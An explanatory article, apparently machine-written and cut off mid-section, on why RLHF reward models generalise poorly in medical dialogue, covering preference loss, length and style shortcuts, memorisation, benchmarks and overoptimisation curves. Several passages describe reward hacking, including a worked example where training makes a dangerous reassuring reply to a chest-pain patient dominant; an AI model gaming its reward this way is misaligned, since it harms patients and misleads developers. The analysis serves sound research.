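# Why Reward Models Fail to Generalise in Open-Ended Medical Dialogue, and What Physician Supervision Costs

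## What a reward model is and why medical dialogue needs one

A reward model is a neural network that gives a numerical score to an answer in its context. Developers train it on human comparisons of answers, then use its scores to train the language model that talks to users. Researchers call that language model the policy and the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the method, which ChatGPT made famous, to problems whose goal is hard to specify.

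Patients describe symptoms in their own words, leave out important details, and want to know what to do next. A developer who wants to train a language model to answer them better needs a way to measure the quality of its answers.

### One message, two replies

Suppose a 52-year-old man writes that his chest feels tight after he runs and that the feeling fades when he rests. He asks whether it is serious. One reply is that this pattern can be a sign of narrowed heart arteries, and that he should stop running until a doctor has seen him, this week if possible. It also lists the symptoms for which he should call an ambulance. Another reply starts with questions about how long this has been going on, whether it ever comes on at rest, and whether he smokes or has asthma. It also includes advice to call an ambulance if his chest feels tight right now.

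If he had asked for 17 × 23, a program could compare the reply with 391 and return a one or a zero. Developers call this a verifiable reward, and it works well for mathematics and code. The two replies about his chest cannot be checked this way. A reference text would not help much, because two good replies may have hardly a sentence in common. The eventual diagnosis would not show which reply was better either, because even if tests later show asthma, it was right to mention heart disease given what he had written. Which reply serves him better depends partly on facts outside the text, such as whether he will come back to answer the questions and how soon he can see a doctor.

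According to *InfiMed-ORBIT* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a medical reply must be correct, but it must also recognise risks, ask for missing information, manage uncertainty and guide the patient safely. The reply with the warnings does more to address risk, and the one with the questions does more to fill in missing information. Comparisons are attractive as training data because a physician can weigh one reply against the other and pick one, even if she could not write down the rule she used.

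The physician's choice between two replies records very little of her judgment. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a single score has to represent many dimensions of quality, and that the label does not record which of them decided the comparison. If she chose the first reply for its list of danger signs, the data show only that she chose it.

### From comparisons to a score

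OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, set the pattern that most later work follows. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. They first wrote example answers, which OpenAI used to fine-tune a language model with supervised learning. Then they ranked between four and nine outputs for the same prompt. A ranking of nine outputs contains 36 preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same conversation and a label for the better one. OpenAI trained the reward model on rankings for 33,000 prompts. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so the training labels were noisy.

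The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. To fit that number to the labels, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

The training loss for a pair is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the answer the person chose. Suppose the physician chose the reply with the warnings, and the reward model scores it 1.2 and the other reply 0.2. The gap in scores is 1, so the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. Other gaps give the following values.

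| Score of chosen reply minus score of rejected reply | Probability of the physician's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Even when the reward model already ranks a pair correctly, widening the gap between the two scores from 1 to 3 lowers the loss from 0.31 to 0.05, and no finite gap brings it to zero. Training therefore keeps pushing the scores apart, using any difference between the texts that helps, whether or not the physician cared about it. Lambert notes that developers usually make only one pass over the data to avoid overfitting. When OpenAI shuffled all the comparisons together for InstructGPT, the reward model overfit after even one pass, so OpenAI instead processed all the pairs from each prompt as a single unit.

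The formula uses only the gap between two scores, so a pair scored −4 and −5 is equivalent to a pair scored 1.2 and 0.2. No score therefore marks a reply as safe, which matters more in medicine than elsewhere. When someone is asked to pick the better of two dangerous replies, their pick still becomes the "chosen" answer. Developers can set a zero point by convention, as OpenAI did when it shifted the scores so that its contractors' own answers averaged zero, but that zero has no clinical meaning.

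Bhujel (2026), in *PrivMedChat*, applied the same pipeline and loss to doctor–patient dialogues, but without having physicians compare replies. Physicians' existing replies were labelled as chosen, and the rejected replies came from a general language model told to answer the same patients as a non-expert. This produced roughly 10,000 to 50,000 pairs. Bhujel says the aim was to avoid costly clinician annotation. The labels therefore record who wrote each reply, as a proxy for a judgement about which reply is better.

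### Training the policy on the score

Once the reward model is trained, the policy generates answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. These prompts need no human labels, and OpenAI used 31,000 of them for InstructGPT.

A physician cannot replace the reward model because training requires too many scores. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a project on mathematical reasoning, drew on about 144,000 questions and sampled 64 answers to each question it used. One pass over a set of that size would require about 9.2 million scores. A reward model that worked only on its training pairs would be useless, since people have already judged those. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) describes the scoring of unseen prompts and answers as a main advantage of RLHF, but treats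 reliable scoring of unseen data as an open problem.

Developers do not let the policy chase the score freely. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the model it started as:

training signal = score − β × log(probability of the answer under the policy / probability under the starting model)

The average of the logarithm over the policy's answers is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from its starting point. The constant β sets the size of the penalty. With β at 0.04, an answer that has become 150 times likelier than it was at the start loses about 0.2 points of reward. If that answer scores one point higher, the policy still gains reward by moving towards it. The penalty is meant to limit overoptimisation, in which further training raises the measured reward but lowers true quality.

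InstructGPT used PPO, an algorithm that needs an additional network to estimate the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which doesn't need that network. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four replies to the man with the tight chest scored 0.2, 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4, the average would be 0.8 and the results would be about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The update would then make the last two replies more likely and the first two less likely. GRPO also adds the KL term directly to the loss instead of deducting it from the reward. The rewards can come from a reward model, from a check against a known answer or, as in ORBIT, from a language model that scores the reply against written criteria.

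Lambert points out that, as a side effect, that division gives extra weight to prompts whose answers score nearly alike. If the four replies had scored 0.79, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81, the best and worst would have come out at plus and minus 1.41, a slightly stronger push than before, even though their scores differ by only 0.02. The reward model's error on medical replies is probably larger than that, and if so, the policy is learning from noise on such prompts.

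### What "fail to generalise" can mean

Wang and colleagues designed ORBIT to replace this pipeline because of the problems they see with reward models. In the ICML 2026 conference abstract of *InfiMed-ORBIT*, they write that reinforcement learning in open-ended domains like medical consultation must either rely on "supervision-intensive reward models that often fail to generalize" or face reward hacking, where a policy earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the task better. In the paper itself, they call reward models "costly to construct, highly domain-dependent, and fragile under distribution shift". Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is applied to.

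The ORBIT paper presents this claim as motivation, not as a finding, though many people in the field would agree with it. Its main results compare ORBIT with other language models, but not with a policy trained on the same dialogues using a learned reward model. Evidence for the claim therefore has to come from elsewhere, and what counts as evidence depends on what the reward model is supposed to generalise to.

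**New conversations.** A reward model trained on questions about rashes and colds may have to score replies to a man with a tight chest. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) call this prompt shift in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. To isolate it, they trained on comparisons of Reddit post summaries and tested on comparisons of news article summaries, with the same people labelling both.

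**New kinds of answer.** In what Lin and colleagues call response shift, the patient's message is familiar but the reply is not. RLHF causes this by design, because the policy changes as it trains and its answers drift away from the ones people compared. *DeepSeekMath* acknowledges that an old reward model may not be good enough to supervise the current policy, so it keeps retraining the reward model on the policy's latest answers, mixed with 10% of older data. OpenAI could also collect fresh comparisons on its newest policy, though most of the InstructGPT comparisons came from the earlier, supervised models. Bhujel's reward model looks vulnerable to response shift because it learned to separate physicians' replies from those of a model playing a non-expert, and a policy in mid-training may write replies unlike either.

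Performance under both kinds of shift is usually measured by accuracy, which *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) defines as the share of unseen preference pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher score, with ties counting half. Random guessing would score 0.5. Accuracy doesn't measure the size of the gap between scores, so *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) also tests calibration, which is whether people prefer an answer 73% of the time, for example, when the scores imply a probability of 0.73. Under shift, a reward model can stay accurate but lose calibration, or stay calibrated but lose accuracy.

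Lin and colleagues found that accuracy dropped outside the training data for all three base language models, in tests that mixed the two kinds of shift. Separately trained reward models generalised better than the implicit scores from direct preference optimisation, a method that trains no separate reward model. But the models had only two to seven billion parameters, and the data were general chat, instructions and summaries. The results make ORBIT's claim plausible for medicine, but the experiment did not test it on medical dialogue.

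A reward model can also rank answers just as its labellers would and still be wrong for the job, because the job requires a different standard of quality. OpenAI built this mismatch into InstructGPT by telling its contractors to put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. It said it prioritised those two in the evaluations because they were what it really cared about.

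Even when clinicians compare the answers, the ones they prefer may not be safer. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) reports 26,804 blinded comparisons of answers from 13 language models, made by more than 736 clinicians. The clinicians also rated answers for harmlessness on a scale from −2 to +2, where a negative rating marks a clinically meaningful failure. GPT-OSS 120B, the model they preferred most, failed in 18.0% of its harmlessness ratings, while Llama 3.3 70B, second from the bottom in preference, failed in 6.8%. More preferred models did not always fail more often, since DeepSeek-Chat ranked third in preference and failed in only 5.0%. The figures do not show which model is safest, because the models did not all answer the same cases.

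Elhassan and colleagues studied the labels but did not train a reward model on them. A reward model that predicted these clinicians' votes perfectly, for every new patient and every new style of reply, would score 100% on held-out comparisons and still rate some of the less safe answers higher. Correcting this would require asking the clinicians a different question, because more comparisons of the same kind would repeat the problem.

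## Shortcuts that reward models learn from preference data

A reward model can fit correct labels by relying on the wrong features. Suppose physicians compare pairs of replies and usually choose the one that lists the danger signs. Those replies also tend to be longer, so the model can lower the Bradley–Terry loss by scoring length instead of warnings. Length is then a shortcut, meaning a feature that accompanies preference in the training data without causing it.

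A shortcut can be hard to notice. If the longer reply wins in 70% of the pairs, a reward model that only compares lengths will be 70% accurate, both on its training pairs and on unseen pairs from the same source. That would look respectable, since InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another only slightly more often. The lowest average loss this model can reach is 0.61, against 0.69 for guessing. To get lower, a reward model has to do more than compare lengths, because the physicians chose the shorter reply in the other 30% of pairs. It could learn what the physicians cared about, or it could memorise those pairs, which would not help it score replies to a new patient who needs a short answer.

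### Measuring what a reward model memorises

In *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova tried to find out what reward models actually do with such pairs. They measured counterfactual memorization, which compares reward models that trained on a pair with reward models that did not:

counterfactual memorization = average probability of the chosen answer with the pair in training − average probability with the pair held out

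The probabilities come from the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose a physician preferred "Call an ambulance now" to three careful paragraphs. If reward models trained on this pair give her choice an average probability of 0.95, and those trained without it give 0.35, the pair's counterfactual memorization is the difference, 0.60. The reward models predict her choice only when they have trained on this pair, because the rest of the data does not lead them to it. A pair with averages of 0.97 and 0.92 scores only 0.05, because reward models can learn to predict that choice from other pairs. A pair with averages of 0.40 and 0.35 also scores 0.05, although both averages favour the rejected response, so Verhoeven and colleagues also analysed the two averages separately.

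The study used two datasets of multi-turn conversations, neither of them medical, in which the people who wrote the prompts also judged the answers. PRISM has 57,900 preference pairs from about 1,400 people. In the first turn, they rated up to four answers from a pool of 21 language models on a scale from 1 to 100, and the winning model wrote all the later answers. The part of COMMUNITY that the study used has 137,000 pairs from about 770 people, who picked the best of four answers written by the same language model.

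For each dataset, the researchers trained the same kind of reward model on 25 overlapping subsets. Each pair of answers appeared in 20 of them. They split the data by user so that a reward model could not learn a person's tastes from one conversation and apply them to an unseen one from the same person. They annotated every answer with 84 features, such as length, emotional tone, and whether it complied with the request or refused. They then trained a small network to predict the results for each pair from the differences between its two answers and from the datasets' own information about users and models. The table gives R², the share of the variation in those results that the predictions account for.

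| Quantity predicted | PRISM | COMMUNITY |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen answer, pair in training | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Probability of the chosen answer, pair held out | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Counterfactual memorization | 0.39 | 0.33 |

On PRISM, the predictions account for about half of the variation in how the reward models treat unseen pairs. That is a lot given that none of the 84 features measures whether an answer is correct, though the network could also use how strongly the users had preferred one answer.

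### What the reward models memorised

Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models mostly memorised the obvious cases, when ideally they would handle those with general rules and memorise only the close calls. Training on a pair helped most when the user had strongly preferred one answer, but a strong preference hardly helped the models judge pairs they had not been trained on. The researchers' explanation is that a reward model can safely push the scores of an easy pair further apart, which lowers the loss without teaching it anything it can use on other pairs.

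The PRISM result needs some caution because the training loss included the size of the user's preference, which partly built in a link between that size and the fit to training pairs. The loss for COMMUNITY had no such term, and preference strength was still the best predictor of memorization there. However, COMMUNITY has no ratings, so its preference strength is an estimate based on cases where several people had seen the same prompt.

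On PRISM, the best predictor of memorisation was which language model had written each answer. The reward models were not given the language models' names but could pick up on their style, and their average scores ranked the 21 language models much as the users did. The reward models had learned which language models' answers people tend to like, and had memorised the exceptions. When a usually popular language model had written the worse answer, the reward models did badly on new pairs but only moderately worse than usual on pairs they had trained on.

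This could not happen on COMMUNITY, where one model wrote everything. There the reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education. These users did not differ from the others in their English or the topics they discussed, but nearly all of them had joined in a second recruitment wave aimed at less educated people. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models memorised a trace of how the dataset was put together. That is plausible, but education and recruitment wave overlap so heavily that it is hard to tell which matters.

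The third result is closest to the 70% example. The next table shows how much three groups of features contributed, on average, to the reward models' predicted performance.

| Group of features | PRISM, in training | PRISM, held out | COMMUNITY, in training | COMMUNITY, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the user's preference | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
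| Behaviours such as complying or refusing | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

Length and complexity had about twice as much influence on unseen pairs as on pairs from training. The reward models did well on new pairs when the chosen answer was longer or more complex. When it was shorter, they tended to get the pair right only if they had memorised it. A separate analysis gave similar results on PRISM, using a network that extracted recurring features from the answers without a prepared list. The chosen answers in the most heavily memorised pairs were brief, and some were a single word.

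Compliance followed the same pattern. The reward models generalised well to pairs in which the user preferred the answer that complied with their request, but had to memorise pairs in which the user preferred a refusal. The same was true of disclaimers on PRISM.

Both habits would be a problem in medicine. The best reply to someone with crushing chest pain may be a single sentence, and someone who wants antibiotics for a cold should get a polite refusal. A medical reward model that behaved like these would be least reliable on such replies.

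### Would a larger reward model do the same?

The main experiment used a small language model, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters. The researchers tuned it with LoRA, which saves compute by freezing the original weights and training a small number of added ones, here about 2% of the total. The resulting reward models were right on only 63% of unseen pairs in PRISM and 69% in COMMUNITY. A model this weak might rely on length because it cannot detect better signs of quality.

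Verhoeven and colleagues repeated the PRISM experiment in reduced form with a three-billion-parameter model from the same family. The larger model memorised slightly more and did little better on unseen pairs, and the same groups of features predicted its memorisation. The results are therefore less likely to be specific to one very small model, but three billion parameters is still small for a reward model, and Verhoeven and colleagues draw no conclusions about models above ten billion.

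The use of LoRA probably makes the memorisation look milder, since earlier studies found that methods of this kind memorise less than full training does. Making three passes over the data has the opposite effect. The researchers did this to study memorisation, although accuracy was best after one pass, at 65% and 72%. Developers usually stop after one pass, as Lambert notes, so their reward models should memorise less than these did. That habit may be changing, because *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than one pass can improve a reward model.

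A more basic limit is that the study found only associations. It did not test whether lengthening an answer without changing its content raised the score. Several benchmarks for reward models include tests close to this.

### Changing the style and watching the score

Verhoeven and colleagues cite papers from 2023 and 2024 that had already tied reward model scores to answer length. They also cite work in which developers replaced the reward model with a simple measure of surface features and often trained a policy that was hardly any worse.

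*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) separates style from content. For each prompt, it includes a correct and an incorrect answer from the same language model, so that the correct answer doesn't also come from the model that writes better. Each answer appears in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points.

One of their examples is a single sentence about Schrödinger's cat. A reward model with eight billion parameters gave the correct version, which says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, a score of 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", which is wrong, lowered the score by 0.01 to 4.47. Padding the wrong sentence with a clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics then raised the score by 0.19 to 4.66.

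Across the whole benchmark, Skywork-Reward, then one of the best reward models, picked the correct answer only 46.6% of the time when the incorrect one had the more attractive style, which is below the 50% expected from chance. Nemotron-340B-Reward, which has 340 billion parameters, averaged 69.5% over all combinations of style. These figures are two years old and newer reward models may do better, but the results suggest that small model size alone doesn't explain the shortcuts.

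High scores on the standard test did not rule out this weakness. *RewardBench* (2024) is a collection of prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and by early 2025 the leading reward models were right on at least 95% of them. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) edited these items in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better, and all ten reward models tested lost accuracy. Some edits were designed to mislead the models, but paraphrasing both answers or adding typing errors also lowered accuracy, which matters for a system that has to read messages from worried patients.

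The mathematics items also contained a shortcut, because the correct solution always had its final answer in a box and the incorrect one always had it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell in one case from above 95% to 73%. The ranking of the reward models also changed, and the model that was most accurate on the original items lost first place under 18 of the 28 edits. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) gives another reason to distrust the leaderboard, reporting that among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies.

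Malik and colleagues built their newer benchmark mostly from previously unpublished prompts by real users. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original, and Verhoeven and colleagues take this as a sign that familiar prompts had inflated the earlier results. Some of the drop must come from the format, though. The original benchmark offered two answers per prompt, while most of the new one offers four, only one of which is correct. A reward model that scores the correct answer above any given wrong one 95% of the time would score it above all three only 86% of the time if its errors were independent. Because the prompts and the format changed together, the drop does not show how much of the earlier success came from familiarity.

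Even so, the best reward model in their results averaged 84.1%. It scored 96.7% on safety but only 66.3% on precise instructions, such as a request to answer without using the letter u.

### Training on paraphrases

Wu and colleagues also tested a remedy. They had a language model paraphrase each training answer, then penalised the reward model for scoring the two versions differently:

loss = (score − human rating)² + α × (score − score of the paraphrase)²

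The penalty weight α is 10. The table shows percentage accuracy on the original and edited RewardBench items.

| Items | Standard, original | Standard, edited | With penalty, original | With penalty, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

The penalty improved accuracy on edited items in three of the four categories, and the improvement extended to kinds of edit that were not in training, which is evidence of generalisation. However, accuracy on the original items fell in every category, and on safety items the new reward model was worse on both the original and the edited versions. Wu and colleagues suggest that the decline on safety items happened because their training data had no explicit safety examples. A developer of a medical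 reward model would therefore want such examples in the data before using the same penalty.

### When the reference answer always wins

Developers can create a shortcut when they avoid paying physicians to compare answers. Medical question datasets usually include reference answers, so a developer can label the reference "preferred" and the model's own answer "rejected". References tend to be short and structured, while language models tend to explain at length, so length alone often predicts the label.

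Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Fine-Grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs*, used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train models that answer questions about medical images. DPO uses the change in the probability that the model gives to an answer as an implicit reward, so it needs no separate reward model. After training, the models' answers had shrunk to about the length of the reference answers. The implicit reward separated preferred answers from rejected ones better than before, but the models' medical accuracy had barely improved.

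Here the shortcut was brevity, whereas the PRISM reward models favoured long answers. A reward model learns whichever difference its data contain, so a fixed penalty on long answers would help with one dataset and hurt with another.

To fix this, the researchers removed the difference in style between the answers in each pair. They either wrote both answers in the short style of the references or changed only the clinically decisive words in the model's own answer, such as "left" to "right". The table shows the percentage accuracy of HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, a medical model, on two sets of questions about radiology images. Closed questions, unlike open ones, have a fixed set of possible answers.

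| Training pairs | SLAKE, closed | SLAKE, open | VQA-RAD, closed | VQA-RAD, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 70.3 | 47.5 | 68.6 | 40.5 |
| Reference preferred to the model's own answer | 73.6 | 47.8 | 70.9 | 38.9 |
| Both answers in the reference style | 80.8 | 52.4 | 73.6 | 44.2 |
| Both answers in the model's style | 79.4 | 55.4 | 71.7 | 39.5 |

The mismatched pairs helped slightly on closed questions, so the model may have learned some medicine from them. On open questions, which are closer to a conversation, accuracy stayed flat on one dataset and fell on the other. Pairs in the model's own style gave better results in every column, but still left accuracy on open VQA-RAD questions slightly lower than before training.

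Even with matched pairs, DPO can reward the wrong words because it spreads a single preference over the whole answer. Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues gave the same radiology reports to three trained models and recorded which model had most increased the probability of the medical terms. By chance, each would come first on a third of the reports. The DPO model came first on 14% of the correct reports, while a model trained with the researchers' own method, which rewards only the words that differ between the two answers, came first on 59%.

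All the accuracy figures come from the standard test portions of the datasets used for training, so the model faced new questions but familiar kinds of images and a familiar reference style. The experiment therefore shows that matching the style works within a dataset. It does not show whether matching would help with scans from another hospital, let alone with patients describing symptoms in their own words.

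It is also uncertain how far the result applies to separate reward models. They train on the same kind of pairs as DPO, with the same kind of loss, so they could learn the same shortcut, but Lin and colleagues found that they generalise better than DPO's implicit rewards.

Bhujel's doctor–patient data would be a good test of whether reward models learn shortcuts, because physicians' replies are always labelled as better than a language model's. Any consistent difference between how physicians and the language model write therefore predicts the label, whether or not the advice is sound. A reward model could score very well on held-out pairs without being able to tell safe advice from dangerous advice. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend testing reward models on users or answer-writing models that were absent from training. For Bhujel's reward model, a harder and more useful test would be pairs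 in which physicians wrote both replies and one reply is wrong.

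## What happens when a policy is trained against a reward model

Even a reward model that is accurate on held-out pairs could be a poor target for training. Those pairs come from the same sources as the training pairs, so accuracy on them mostly reflects ordinary answers. Training a policy amounts to searching for the highest-scoring answers, which are rarely ordinary. Some score highly because they are good and others because the reward model overrates them, and a longer search finds more of the overrated ones.

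Suppose the starting model could send the man whose chest feels tight after he runs any of 1,000 replies, all equally likely. The reward model scores 999 of them correctly, from 0 to 1. The remaining reply assures him that he has pulled a muscle and can keep running. Its true value is −1, but the reward model gives it a 2. Only about 0.2% of random pairs include this reply, so the reward model ranks at least 99.8% of pairs correctly.

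The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n replies and the system sends the one with the highest score. The man gets the dangerous reply about 1% of the time when n is 10, and 63% of the time when n is 1,000. Reinforcement learning could make it almost the only reply the policy writes. A KL penalty with β at 0.04 would do little to prevent this, because the penalty for settling on any one of the 1,000 replies is only 0.28 points, and the dangerous one scores at least one point more than the rest.

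Regret is the true reward that a policy loses compared with the best policy available. If the best reply is worth 1, the regret here is close to 2 points, the most this example allows. The reward model's average error is tiny because the dangerous reply is rare, but training makes that reply common, so the regret is large. Low error on labelled pairs is therefore weak evidence of low regret unless those pairs cover the answers that the policy will end up giving. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites a 2023 proof by Zhu and colleagues that a policy trained on the ordinary fitted reward can fail. The proof also shows that training on a pessimistic version, which lowers scores where the data leave more doubt, succeeds if the comparisons have enough coverage.

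### The overoptimisation curves

The best-known measurements of this effect come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The researchers needed too many labels to buy them from people, so they used a six-billion-parameter "gold" reward model from the InstructGPT project instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90% of them to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

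To express how far the policy had moved, they used d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold score, set to zero at the start, followed a different curve for each method:

best-of-n sampling: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, a larger α means a faster rise and a larger β means an earlier fall. The table uses illustrative constants, with α set to 1 for both methods and β set to 0.1 for best-of-n sampling and 0.4 for reinforcement learning.

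| d | KL divergence | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| 12 | 144 | −2.4 | 0.1 |

The best-of-n curve peaks at a distance of d = 5 and falls back to zero gain at d = 10, beyond which the policy is worse than when it started. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at about d = 4.5 and returns to zero at about d = 12.2. For any values of the constants, best-of-n sampling loses its whole gain at twice the distance of its peak, and reinforcement learning does so at about 2.7 times the distance of its own peak.

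In practice, d is smaller for best-of-n sampling. Its KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion answers per prompt. Gao and colleagues went up to 60,000 answers, or a d of about 3.2. They chose their formula after seeing runs with at most 1,000 answers, so the larger run tested it. Reinforcement learning required a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the policy and to overoptimise it, so the same d does not mean the same amount of optimisation under the two methods.

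The proxy score keeps rising after the gold score starts to fall, and eventually grows roughly in proportion to d. A developer who watched only the proxy score would see steady progress.

Gao and colleagues explain the shape of the curves by two effects, one of which is noise. If a proxy score is true quality plus random error, selecting for high scores partly selects for lucky errors. For example, if both quality and error are normally distributed and the error has half the variance of quality, each extra point of proxy score brings, on average, only 0.67 points of quality. Noise of this kind would slow the rise of the gold score but could never reverse it.

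One proposed explanation for the fall is distribution shift. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training comparisons, but a policy can learn to write answers so long that more words no longer help. A learned shortcut that lowers accuracy on held-out pairs by a few points can therefore become the main thing the policy optimises.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores fell less during optimisation. A larger policy gained less from optimisation because it was better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over the same comparisons gave no better gold score than one pass, while four times as many comparisons gave a much better one. A medical developer probably cannot make up for a small set of physician labels by training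 on it repeatedly.

In this setup the gold model is right by definition, but people's labels can differ from what they want, as the clinicians' votes collected by Elhassan and colleagues suggest. A policy trained on people's labels would have that problem as well as overoptimisation. The gold model and the proxies also share an architecture, so they may make the same mistakes, which would make the proxies look better than they would if judged against people.

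### What later work added

Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that do without a separate reward model, such as direct preference optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tests these methods using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. The reinforcement learning curve also fits them well, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Adding a correction for length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, but it did not stop overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

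Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the curves depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues propose one. In a simplified model where the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution, they prove an upper limit on how much a policy can improve:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, σ is the standard deviation of true quality, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. This share roughly measures how much comparisons made for one prompt help with another.

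Suppose a developer has 10,000 comparisons and p is 1%. The logarithm is then 5.3, so the limit on the gain stops rising once K passes 5.3. Moving the policy further risks overoptimisation without raising this limit. Doubling the number of comparisons raises that point only to 6.0. In medicine p may well be small, since comparisons of advice about rashes probably provide little information about advice on chest pain.

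To test the rule, the researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with up to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons on general prompts. The best gold score grew in line with the square root of log M, with an R² between 0.95 and 0.99. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted about equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the diminishing returns. The pattern held when random noise flipped a third of the labels. The tests covered only best-of-n sampling and a method that reweights existing answers, and the researchers did not train a policy or collect human labels for them.

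### Accurate reward models that barely move the policy

Some reward models have the opposite problem: training against them changes the policy very slowly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trace this to low reward variance, which means that the answers the policy is currently likely to give receive similar scores. Even a perfectly accurate reward model can have a reward variance close to zero.

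Suppose a reward model ranks every possible reply to the man correctly, but scores all the replies that the policy is likely to write between 0.79 and 0.81. Only absurd replies that the policy never writes score much lower. The training signal is then very weak. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to gain a fixed amount of reward grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the variance in reward across the policy's replies. Cutting that variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes the minimum time ten times longer. GRPO rescales rewards, which should partly compensate but risks training the policy on noise.

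In their main experiment, they used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the ground truth and a language model with 2.8 billion parameters as the policy. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of two kinds of comparison. One kind compared the starting policy's own answers, and the other used answers from UltraFeedback, an existing dataset. They made a sixth reward model by compressing the ground-truth scores without changing their order. The table shows four of the six.

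| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half and half | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate ones. In the first couple of passes over the prompts, training on one of the imperfect reward models worked better than training directly on the ground truth. Accuracy mattered more in longer runs, where the gains from imperfect reward models levelled off sooner and could reverse. It also matters more for best-of-n sampling, where a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

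A developer who tested only on held-out pairs from the dataset would pick the wrong reward model from this table. Among the three imperfect models, the one with the highest accuracy on those pairs had the lowest accuracy on the policy's own answers. Razin and colleagues report that reward models with this pattern of accuracy trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. They also found that the best reward model depended on the starting policy, so a medical reward model that worked well for one developer might not work well for another.

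### What a conversation adds

Preference labels usually compare two replies to the same fixed history. In a consultation, though, each reply also affects what the patient writes next.

Suppose physicians label replies from an early policy that mostly gives advice straight away. After getting advice, the man with the tight chest tends to ask which doctor he should see or whether he can still walk to work, and the physicians label replies to those messages too. When one reply in a pair gives advice and the other asks questions, they usually prefer the one that asks questions. The reward model learns this preference, and the policy starts to ask more questions.

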